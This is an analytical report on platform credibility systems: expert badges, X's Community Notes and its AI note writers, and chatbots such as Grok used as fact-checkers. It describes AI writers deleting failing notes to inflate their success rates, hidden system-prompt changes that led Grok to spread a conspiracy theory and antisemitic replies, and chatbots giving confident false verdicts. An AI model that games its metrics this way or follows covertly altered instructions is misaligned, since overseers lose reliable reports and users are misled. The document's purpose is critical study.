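| Scheme | What the badge or admission certifies | What a wrongly refused expert loses | Known way to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential mark | A licence in the relevant field | The mark | None described in the proposal |
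| YouTube | A health licence, plus conditions on the channel | The label and a place in the health sections | A feedback form for wrong or missing labels |
| X | A subscription and basic account checks | The blue check | A new review after a change of name or photo |
| China | A qualification the platform accepts | Permission to present on the subject | None described by Annie Lab |

YouTube doesn't mention an appeal on its application page. On a separate page, it tells people to send feedback tagged "#healthinfo" if a label is wrong or a health organisation's channel is missing, but it doesn't promise a reply there. X reserves the right to remove a checkmark at any time without notice.

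Relying on existing licences also divides the responsibility for mistakes. Only a medical board can correct its register if it has recorded a suspension against the wrong doctor, but if the platform's software has confused two doctors with the same name, only the platform can fix the error. A doctor who has lost a badge needs to know which mistake occurred, so the platform should at least show them the register entry it used.

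### Licensed people who are wrong

The obvious objection to all of these schemes except X's is that a licensed expert can still be wrong. Amico-Korby and colleagues concede this, and also that people without credentials can have valuable insights. They reply that a mark still gives some guidance to users who would otherwise have none, and leaves them free to listen to anyone else. They acknowledge that the school model risks excluding people without the mark.

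An invented example shows how much depends on the version a platform chooses. Of 1,000 channels giving medical advice, 200 belong to licensed professionals. Four of those 200 and 160 of the other 800 regularly mislead their viewers. If every channel gets the same amount of viewing, 16.4% of it goes to misleading channels.

Now suppose the platform ranks licensed channels higher, so that each gets ten times the audience of an unlicensed one. The share of viewing that goes to misleading channels falls to

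$$\frac{4\times 10 + 160}{200\times 10 + 800} \approx 7.1\%$$

The school model would reduce it further, to 2%, but it would also remove 640 channels that gave sound advice, four for every misleading one.

The misleading doctors still matter, because their share of the viewing that goes to misleading channels rose from 2.4% before the change in ranking to 20% after it. The experiments by Jalbert and colleagues suggest that viewers may also believe them more readily than they believe unlicensed people. A platform that promotes licensed people therefore has a particular duty to watch what they say. YouTube does this to some extent by refusing channels with active strikes, but to issue a strike for medical misinformation it has to judge the claim itself, which raises the same difficulties as screening claims.

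Licences can't identify every expert, because many useful skills have no licence. In later work on do-it-yourself videos, Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks argue that the crowd, helped by search and recommendation algorithms, reliably picks out people who know what they are doing. They identify five factors that determine whether a crowd can recognise experts, and conclude that do-it-yourself content has enough of them while content about vaccines or climate change mostly doesn't. This fits Goldman's distinction between claims a novice can and can't check. Someone who follows a video on repairing a tap soon knows whether the tap still drips, but a parent can't tell from one healthy child whether a video about vaccines was right.

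## AI writers in X's Community Notes

X relies on a crowd to correct posts about vaccines, wars and elections, although most people can't check such claims for themselves. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write and rate short corrections, and X shows a correction when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes. A year later, AI systems were writing most of the notes that readers see, and nearly all of these AI-written notes came from accounts X runs. People still cast the final votes, and X says they decide which notes appear, but AI systems now make many of the choices before the vote.

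### From a request to a visible note

The program began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A user who thinks a post needs correcting can request a note from the post's menu. Under X's 2024 instructions, *Request a Note*, users needed a verified phone number and could initially make five requests a day. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, see an alert when enough people have requested a note, though they can write one on any post. X requires notes submitted by software to include a link to a source.

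Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses their ratings to give it one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Only notes with the status Helpful appear under the post for everyone. Most notes stay at Needs More Ratings.

New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them when enough of their ratings match each note's eventual status. According to X's *Contributor scores*, also from 2024, a contributor's ratings don't count until they have made at least ten, and X filters out contributors whose scores are too low. This keeps out people who rate at random or maliciously. It also reduces the influence of contributors who rate a note correctly when the crowd gets it wrong.

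### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the method, describes how it codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, then predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

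$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *u* is the rater and *n* the note. The overall mean, *μ*, is the same for every rating. The rater intercept, *i_u*, is higher for people who give generous ratings. The rater factor, *f_u*, represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor, *f_n*, represents how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The algorithm infers the factors from which raters tend to agree with each other, without labels for who is on the left or right.

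Whether a note is published depends mainly on the note intercept, *i_n*, which is the approval that the other terms can't explain. The following example uses a cutoff of 0.40, from the original description of the algorithm. X has since added other rules and can change the cutoff.

Suppose 90 blue raters have a factor of −1 and ten red raters have a factor of +1. All are equally generous, so their intercepts are zero, and the overall mean is 0.30. Every blue rater loves note A and every red rater rejects it, so the algorithm needs values for which

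$$0.30 + i_n - f_n = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

The solution is a note factor of −0.5 and a note intercept of 0.20. Note B is moderately popular with both sides.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 blue raters | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from ten red raters | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 |
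| Result | Hidden | Shown |

Note A has the higher average but fails because the algorithm attributes most of its support to the raters' viewpoint. In this simplified case, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.30, so the size of the blue majority doesn't matter. Even if every blue rater gives a note the top rating, red raters must give it an average of at least 0.4 for it to pass.

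The real algorithm also penalises large values, which holds back notes with few ratings. If both sides like a note equally and its ratings alone would justify an intercept of 0.45, a penalty with a weight of 1 changes the result after *n* ratings to

$$i_n = 0.45 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This illustrative weight gives 0.375 after five ratings, which isn't enough, and 0.41 after ten, which is. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum at about ten ratings for Helpful status and five for Not Helpful. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X.

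*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes a separate filter for polarised notes. It holds back a note if its early supporters come mainly from one side, even when most of its ratings are positive. The note keeps the status Needs More Ratings, which is misleading because only ratings from the other side could help it.

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. The method assumes that people who usually disagree will rarely agree on something false, and some evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid vaccines that found 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate. But that study appeared in 2024, before AI systems wrote notes. A mistake that both sides find plausible could also still get through.

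### How AI writers get in

Anyone can apply to run an AI note writer, an automated account that drafts notes for human raters to accept or reject. It needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and it has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% must contain links that work.
- At least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
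- A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on earlier ratings, scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

These tests don't check whether a note is correct, or whether the page behind a working link supports it. By the time Miller and colleagues wrote their paper, 65 accounts had begun the tests and 32 had gone on to publish notes for rating. Of those 32 accounts, 19 were still active.

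An admitted writer gets a daily quota that depends mainly on its hit rate, which is

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{Helpful} + \text{Not Helpful} + \text{Needs More Ratings}}$$

The 14-day version leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, to avoid punishing writers for covering posts that few people see. The quota rises steeply with the rate.

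| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

New writers may post up to ten notes a day. If at least eight of a writer's last ten verdicts were Not Helpful, its quota falls to two a day. These limits are a sensible defence against spam, but they also reward writers for avoiding disputed topics. A writer that covers only disputed political claims and has a hit rate of 6% may post 22 notes a day, while one that covers celebrity gossip and has a hit rate of 16% may post 260.

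People can write notes on any post, but AI writers must choose from four feeds that X fills with posts users have questioned. In June 2026 the smallest feed received about 428 posts a day, each of which several people had asked to have corrected. Half were more than ten hours old when they appeared there. The largest received about 24,000 a day, including posts that only one person had questioned, for example by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether they were true. Half of the posts in this feed were less than about three hours old. To use it, an AI writer needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the previous 90 days.

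### X's own writer

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same quotas. Their evaluation covers 2 to 29 June 2026, when they stopped changing the system in order to measure it. The table shows what happened to posts from the largest feed.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
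| Selected by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Writer produced a draft | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note became Helpful | 946 |

The Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note, based on the post's text, how many people have seen and shared it, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. Before the model was applied, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which human volunteers had written Helpful notes. The model reduced that to 55.8%, removing nearly a quarter of such posts from the feed.

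Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts. One is a standard model with detailed instructions, and X trained the other further on Community Notes data. Either can produce no note if the post seems accurate or there are no good sources. ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each.

Other models, called rejectors, then check the draft for reasons not to submit it. One predicts whether raters will find it helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, looking for repeated mistakes. A third examines screenshots of the post and its sources, for example to check that an allegedly old photograph appears on the older page. After submission, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. If a note hasn't succeeded after one or three hours, the system may submit a revised version.

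Several of these models learned from past ratings, which reflect what readers approve of. The classifier Forethought imagined for notes across the web would have the same limitation. Miller and colleagues measure how often raters approved the notes, how quickly the notes appeared and how many people saw them, but they don't report an independent check of whether the notes were true.

By their own measures, the Community Writer did well.

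| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes rated Helpful | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

The Community Writer used about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as everyone else did, partly because it withdraws failing notes before more people rate them. When another writer proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was the first to propose one 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

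Of the posts that ended up with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues think volunteers saw the AI notes on the first group and found them good enough that they didn't need to write another. That may be right, but some volunteers may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI writer usually posts one first. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined, so readers are seeing many more notes even if people now write fewer.

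These figures leave out Collaborative Notes, which X introduced on 5 February 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that Grok drafts a note when someone requests one. Contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes. Social Media Today quotes X's promise that contributors can watch the note improve in real time. This lets people fix a bad sentence without rejecting the whole note, but they still start from Grok's draft.

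### Are the AI notes better?

Purnell compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones written between September 2025 and March 2026. He published the study through the R Street Institute, an American think tank, and used it to argue against European-style rules for platforms. He found that 18.0% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes rated either Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were Helpful.

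These comparisons favour the AI writers in several ways. All their notes called the post misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes said it wasn't. If none of that 17.6% could have been shown, the fairer figure for people is about 11%. AI writers also work from feeds of posts that users have already questioned. A writer can also improve its success rate among notes with verdicts by deleting likely failures before they receive one. If 18 of a writer's notes are heading for Helpful and eight for Not Helpful, deleting six of the eight in time raises its success rate from 69% to 90%. Some of the 20-point gap Purnell found may have arisen this way.

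Raters who marked an AI note as not helpful were less likely to call it biased than raters who marked a human note as not helpful (21.2% against 33.3%), but about as likely to call it incorrect (31.9% against 31.6%). The most common complaint about these AI notes, at 50.6%, was that the post didn't need a note. In one case, an AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke.

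Purnell estimates that the AI notes replaced about $1.7 million of professional fact-checking, assuming each note would have taken an hour. But that counts every note, including the 82% that readers never saw. At the same hourly rate, the 5,673 Helpful notes would be worth about $313,000, less than the $646,500 he estimates for the time volunteers spent rating AI notes. These figures don't measure the benefit to readers, which could be much greater than either.

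A fairer test compares AI and human notes on the same posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li, 2026) reports such a test, in which researchers ran their own AI writer on X. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts, according to the conference version, *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*. The AI notes usually arrived later, because users had to flag a post before the AI could write about it. They also got fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Miller and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the AI notes were better than the human average after adjusting for this difference in exposure. Li had earlier written a paper with members of X's team, so the test wasn't entirely independent, but ordinary contributors rated the notes.

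The advantage seems to have shrunk as X's AI writer expanded. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, calculates that about 9% of the AI writer's notes become Helpful if deleted notes count as failures. That rate is similar to those of other successful AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

### Six accounts and one owner

Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that eight anonymous AI contributors had written 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Outsiders could not see who ran them. Purnell warned in June that a small number of unknown operators could introduce a consistent bias. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of published notes that AI systems write, alone or with people.

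X created Community Notes so that users, rather than the company, would decide what counted as misinformation. DiResta reports that in September six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated Helpful. Miller and colleagues have published a paper and released their code.

A small group of volunteers had always written many of the notes, though they had no common employer. In 2024 the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the notes rated Helpful, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. The number of people writing notes each month was already mostly falling in 2025, and only 29% of those who started in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. Purnell found no sign that AI notes were replacing human ones up to March 2026, as the monthly number of human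 notes stayed roughly level.

X's accounts follow the same formal rules as other AI writers, but X wrote the rules and owns much of what a writer needs. The Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June to get about 3,600 Helpful notes, or roughly 66 drafts for each one. DiResta points out that few unpaid outsiders could afford that. Many corrections also rely on other posts on X, which the company's engineers can search for free but outsiders have to pay for. The developer of another bot says in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that most of the leading writers use Grok because, unlike other models, it can read the whole thread under a post.

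DiResta also runs her own AI writer, which drafts notes about rumours in US elections and submits them only after she approves them. Government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot may have to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official has already posted. Getting ratings is just as difficult. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts, and about 2% had reached Helpful status when she checked. Her bot's note had received five ratings. To increase its quota, the bot began writing about health as well. Its notes on harmless subjects such as body odour did well, but those saying that Covid vaccines are safe drew hostile responses.

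The bridging algorithm gives some protection against a biased owner, because a slanted note would have to win over the people it was slanted against, but it doesn't prevent a biased choice of posts. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 misleading posts, and a writer submits notes on 900 of one party's and 450 of the other's. If 10% of each group of notes become Helpful, readers will see 90 corrections of the first party and 45 of the second. Even if every note is accurate and has support from both sides, readers would get the impression that one party misleads people twice as often as the other.

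There is no evidence that X does this. It has published the Community Writer's instructions and much of its training code, which is more than most companies would do. Anyone can also access the data on notes and ratings, so an outsider could compare the posts the writer chose with those it skipped. That check is worth doing regularly because Musk owns X and often posts about politics.

### How much the raters decide

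X tells users that a note appears if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. The same rule applies to every AI note. But raters can only choose among the notes they see, and most notes never get a verdict. DiResta says that 88% of notes are stuck in "Needs More Ratings" and that this share has been fairly stable for three years.

A lack of ratings explains only part of this. In June, 54% of the stuck notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough to become Helpful but lacked the necessary agreement among raters. If those proportions still hold, about four in ten of all notes get a reasonable number of ratings but no verdict.

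Purnell proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. He counts 7,040 AI notes that few people had rated, and estimates that 6,193 of them would become Helpful if they got enough ratings. That would roughly double the number of AI notes shown, from 5,673 to 11,866. The estimate assumes those notes are as good as the ones that got verdicts. They may be worse, because Miller and colleagues report that contributors often don't rate notes they find unhelpful. X already gives its most successful writers priority when it notifies raters. Extending that priority would probably save time, but it would also give more attention to the accounts that already have the most, including X's own.

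Slow ratings also limit the raters' influence. In Purnell's data, the median AI note took 6.0 hours to get a verdict and the median human note 6.3 hours, while one in ten took nearly two days or longer. AI writers can produce drafts sooner, but they can't make people agree faster. Miller and colleagues cite research in which attaching a note reduced later reposts by 46%. If 80% of a post's reposts have already happened when the note appears, it prevents only about 9% of the total.

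The raters do worst on polarising subjects such as elections, where corrections might matter most. A July 2026 study in *Science Advances* examined 1.9 million notes from 13 countries and found that the consensus rule itself made it hard for the system to publish corrections on these subjects. AI writers may reduce the problem somewhat. Purnell found that 15.8% of their notes on politics became Helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones, perhaps because they use more neutral language, though they may also have chosen easier political posts. The Notable Post Model learns which posts are likely to get Helpful notes, so it could learn to skip subjects on which raters never agree, leaving raters with even fewer notes on those subjects to consider.

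Small groups of raters can also remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra, which had posted a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine. A note refuting the story reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and within about a day the note had lost that status. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least 20 more such appeals by this account and one other.

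The earlier example shows why this can work. If ten more red raters give note B a zero, the red average falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the note's intercept from 0.45 to 0.275, so ten people overrule 100 and the note disappears. The same group would find it much harder to publish a false note, because that also requires support from the other side. X's filtering of contributors with poor scores makes such attacks harder than in the example, but the bridging algorithm is still much better at keeping bad notes out than at keeping good ones visible.

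Contributors can use the same process to take down a mistaken note by continuing to rate it after it appears, without having to persuade the company. The process is less effective when a note is missing, because a contributor who thinks X's AI writer has ignored an important post can only request a note, or write one and hope that enough people rate it.

### Meta's version

Meta has adopted a similar system. Meta's *Community Notes* says contributors in the United States, rather than outside fact-checking organisations, now decide which posts need more information. Meta is also testing the program in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up but notes don't yet appear in public. If the tests go well, it plans to publish notes and move away from its fact-checking program there too.

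Meta promises that it "does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does." X started with much the same principle, and its rules still leave the final rating to people. But the part about who writes the notes stopped being true on X when X's own software became the main author, and outsiders learned this only afterward. Meta could make its promise easier to check by identifying any account it runs that writes notes.

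Replacing fact-checkers with notes also threatens the notes. The AI writers in Purnell's data often cited news agencies and professional fact-checkers, with 2,431 links to Reuters and 1,234 to the fact-checking site Snopes. A language model can find and summarise such an article in seconds, but somebody has to do the reporting first, for example by phoning the election office. Many fact-checking organisations still depend on Meta's payments, and each country that switches to notes puts more of that money at risk.

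## Chatbots used as fact-checkers

A user of X who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a Community Note, and Grok usually posts an answer underneath within about a minute. Volunteers decide whether the public sees the Community Notes that Grok drafts, but nobody checks these replies before they appear. Grok's maker, xAI, can change how it answers at any time.

### Who asks, and about what

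*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports that millions of people call on Grok each week. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), is the first large study of those who want a fact-check. It covers English-language requests made on X to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's chatbot, from February to September 2025. The latest version counts 1,555,275 fact-check requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). An earlier version counted 1,671,841, or 7.6% of everything people asked the two chatbots. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

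People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The difference in ratings could reflect a real difference in accuracy or a bias that the bots share. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people have produced the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of language models, although the models may have learned it from fact-checkers' articles.

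*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on X. It classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as requests for information. About 77% of the users appeared only once, though a sample will miss many people's other requests. Most answers reached small audiences, so a wrong answer from Grok usually misleads fewer people than a wrong Community Note would, unless users pass it on. *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, 2025) reports that when Grok called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda genuine, many people cited its verdict as proof.

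Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how many notes, ratings and requests there would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, all three were lower than projected. But participation was already declining for other reasons, and three months of data is a weak basis for a projection. Bobek and colleagues found that asking Grok about a post didn't predict whether a correction followed.

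### A screener that also says "true"

Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and matched 29,294 of the posts being asked about with Community Notes records. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note when the researchers checked, and those notes had appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

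Among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Community Notes can't be used to confirm a doubted post, because X's code only displays notes that label a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and none could appear. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. In a database covering 39 organisations, about 8% of verdicts were "true". But readers can also be mistaken in rejecting accurate reports, and Wack and Warren cite experiments in which confirming accurate claims made people more likely to believe them.

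The even split between true and false posts also changes which errors matter. The imaginary screener from earlier was right in only 27% of its flags when 2% of claims were false. If half the claims are false, about 95% of its flags are right, but its mistakes in the other direction become much more common. At a base rate of 2%, about one in 470 of the claims it passed was false. At 50%, it is nearly one in ten. A platform that only labels falsehoods says nothing about the posts it passes, whereas a chatbot tells the user that the post is true. (The base rate here is uncertain, because the 51.4% comes from Grok's own verdicts.)

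Users often can't check the verdict from the answer alone. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support.

### When the fact-checkers disagree

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 of the questioned posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, Grok's figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

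The earlier version of the study, with a sample of 100 posts, was less favourable. Grok's bot on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did better than the bot on X, so a good result for a model doesn't guarantee that the product people use is equally good.

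An agreement rate of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time. When it disagrees with a fact-checker, the fact-checker may be the one who is wrong. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are three possible verdicts, one of them right, and each fact-checker chooses it with probability *a*. If their errors are independent and evenly divided between the two wrong verdicts, two fact-checkers agree with probability

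$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

This comes to 59.3% if each fact-checker is right about 75% of the time. A chatbot that is right with probability *g* agrees with one of them with probability

$$ag + \frac{(1-a)(1-g)}{2}$$

which comes to 57.9% if the chatbot is right about 73% of the time. Even a chatbot that never made a mistake would agree with these fact-checkers only 75% of the time. If the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they will all look more accurate than they are.

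The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Opposite answers at least show a user that the claim needs more checking. Agreement is less informative because the bots can make the same error. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, both wrongly confirmed that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran, according to International Business Times' *Grok Shows 'Flaws' In Fact-checking Israel-Iran War*.

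### Tests of newer models

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports one of the more favourable recent results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Some questions assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the two organisations asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise.

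Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, judged against NewsGuard's own fact-checks. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

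All 30 stories were false, so a program that called every story false would have scored 100%. The test can't measure how often chatbots deny true claims, which matters a great deal if half of the posts people ask about are accurate. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context. The first objection is a good reason not to apply the three-quarters figure to everyday use.

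The language of the question also makes a difference. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 tools for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin, which NewsGuard attributes partly to differences in the available sources. In a later audit, Lin and Blachez found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. These failure rates combine refusals, which leave the user uninformed, with answers that repeat the false claim.

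A much harder test is to reproduce a fact-checker's exact rating. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and others gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. The models were scored by macro F1. For each label, this combines the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct with the share of claims PolitiFact gave that label that the model identified, then averages the six results. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six labels were equally common.

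Models relying on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. They still did poorly with web search and more advanced reasoning, but improved when the researchers supplied good evidence. These scores make the models look worse than they would on a choice between true and false, because the measure penalises confusing neighbouring labels as much as confusing opposite ones. Fact-checkers might also disagree about some of the labels.

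Small tests can make chatbots look better than they are. *Althea* (2026), a paper about an AI-assisted checking tool of the same name, compared several products on ten claims. It reports that the tool and ChatGPT (running GPT-5) got all ten right, while Perplexity and ordinary Google Search each missed two. But a tool that is right only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

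### Breaking news

Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on many of the claims in such tests, so a chatbot with web search may only need to find the article. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tried to remove this advantage. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 shortly before publishing their own check.

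Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Most of the models labelled an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT attributed the same video to a fire on a particular street in Tel Aviv in October 2024. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. The errors do show that current products could give confident, convincingly detailed wrong answers about new images.

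The reporters repeated the questions after publishing their articles. Several wrong answers were now right, some with a reference to Full Fact, but others were still wrong. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI replied that the test used its interface for programmers, not the ChatGPT most people know, and that Full Fact had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Both differences could have affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so its result may show only that Gemini could find them.

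A test's timing can change the score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a chatbot correctly judges 60% of new claims and 95% of claims that fact-checkers have already published an article on. If 80% of users ask before the article appears, users as a whole get a right answer 67% of the time. A researcher who asks the same questions a month later, when the articles are out, will report 95%.

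In June 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis of about 130,000 posts. International Business Times reported that when users asked about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some of its answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. A month earlier, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, Grok had misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

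The problem persists in newer versions. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes similar failures after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. X was having its busiest days ever, and it paid users according to how much attention their posts got, which rewarded people who posted fake footage. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a fact-checking service for Iranians. Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers.

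For recent claims, a missing source is often a bigger obstacle than a weak model. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, still prefers to start with chatbots when researching unfamiliar subjects. They can find a debunking in a language he doesn't read, and he usually gets a better answer by telling them to look at the evidence again. This works for someone who goes on to read the sources, but someone who asks "is this true?" under a post and scrolls on doesn't get the same benefit.

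When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, users have few dependable ways to correct it. DuckDuckGo, a search engine with its own AI summaries, asks users to report errors. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its search engine had failed, the search engine stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said some answers had changed. Users without the backing of a news organisation may find it harder to get a correction.

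### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot company steers its product partly through a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. An employee can change a line in minutes, and the change can affect every later answer. The owner or an employee can therefore easily make the chatbot serve their own interests.

In February 2025, shortly before Grok began answering posts on X, users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

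On 14 May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed because the answers were clearly irrelevant. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", saying someone had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims about the country, but that doesn't prove he had any part in the change.

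xAI did publish the prompts. In early July it added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, in public replies that anyone could read. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised four days later. It attributed the behaviour to an update in the code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The update had told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views from those posts.

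According to xAI, the faulty code was active for 16 hours. English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity averaged more than 6,000 a day in the period Renault and colleagues studied, so about 4,000 would have arrived in that time. Most of them were probably unrelated to the subjects on which Grok became extreme, but the people asking had no way to know that its instructions had changed.

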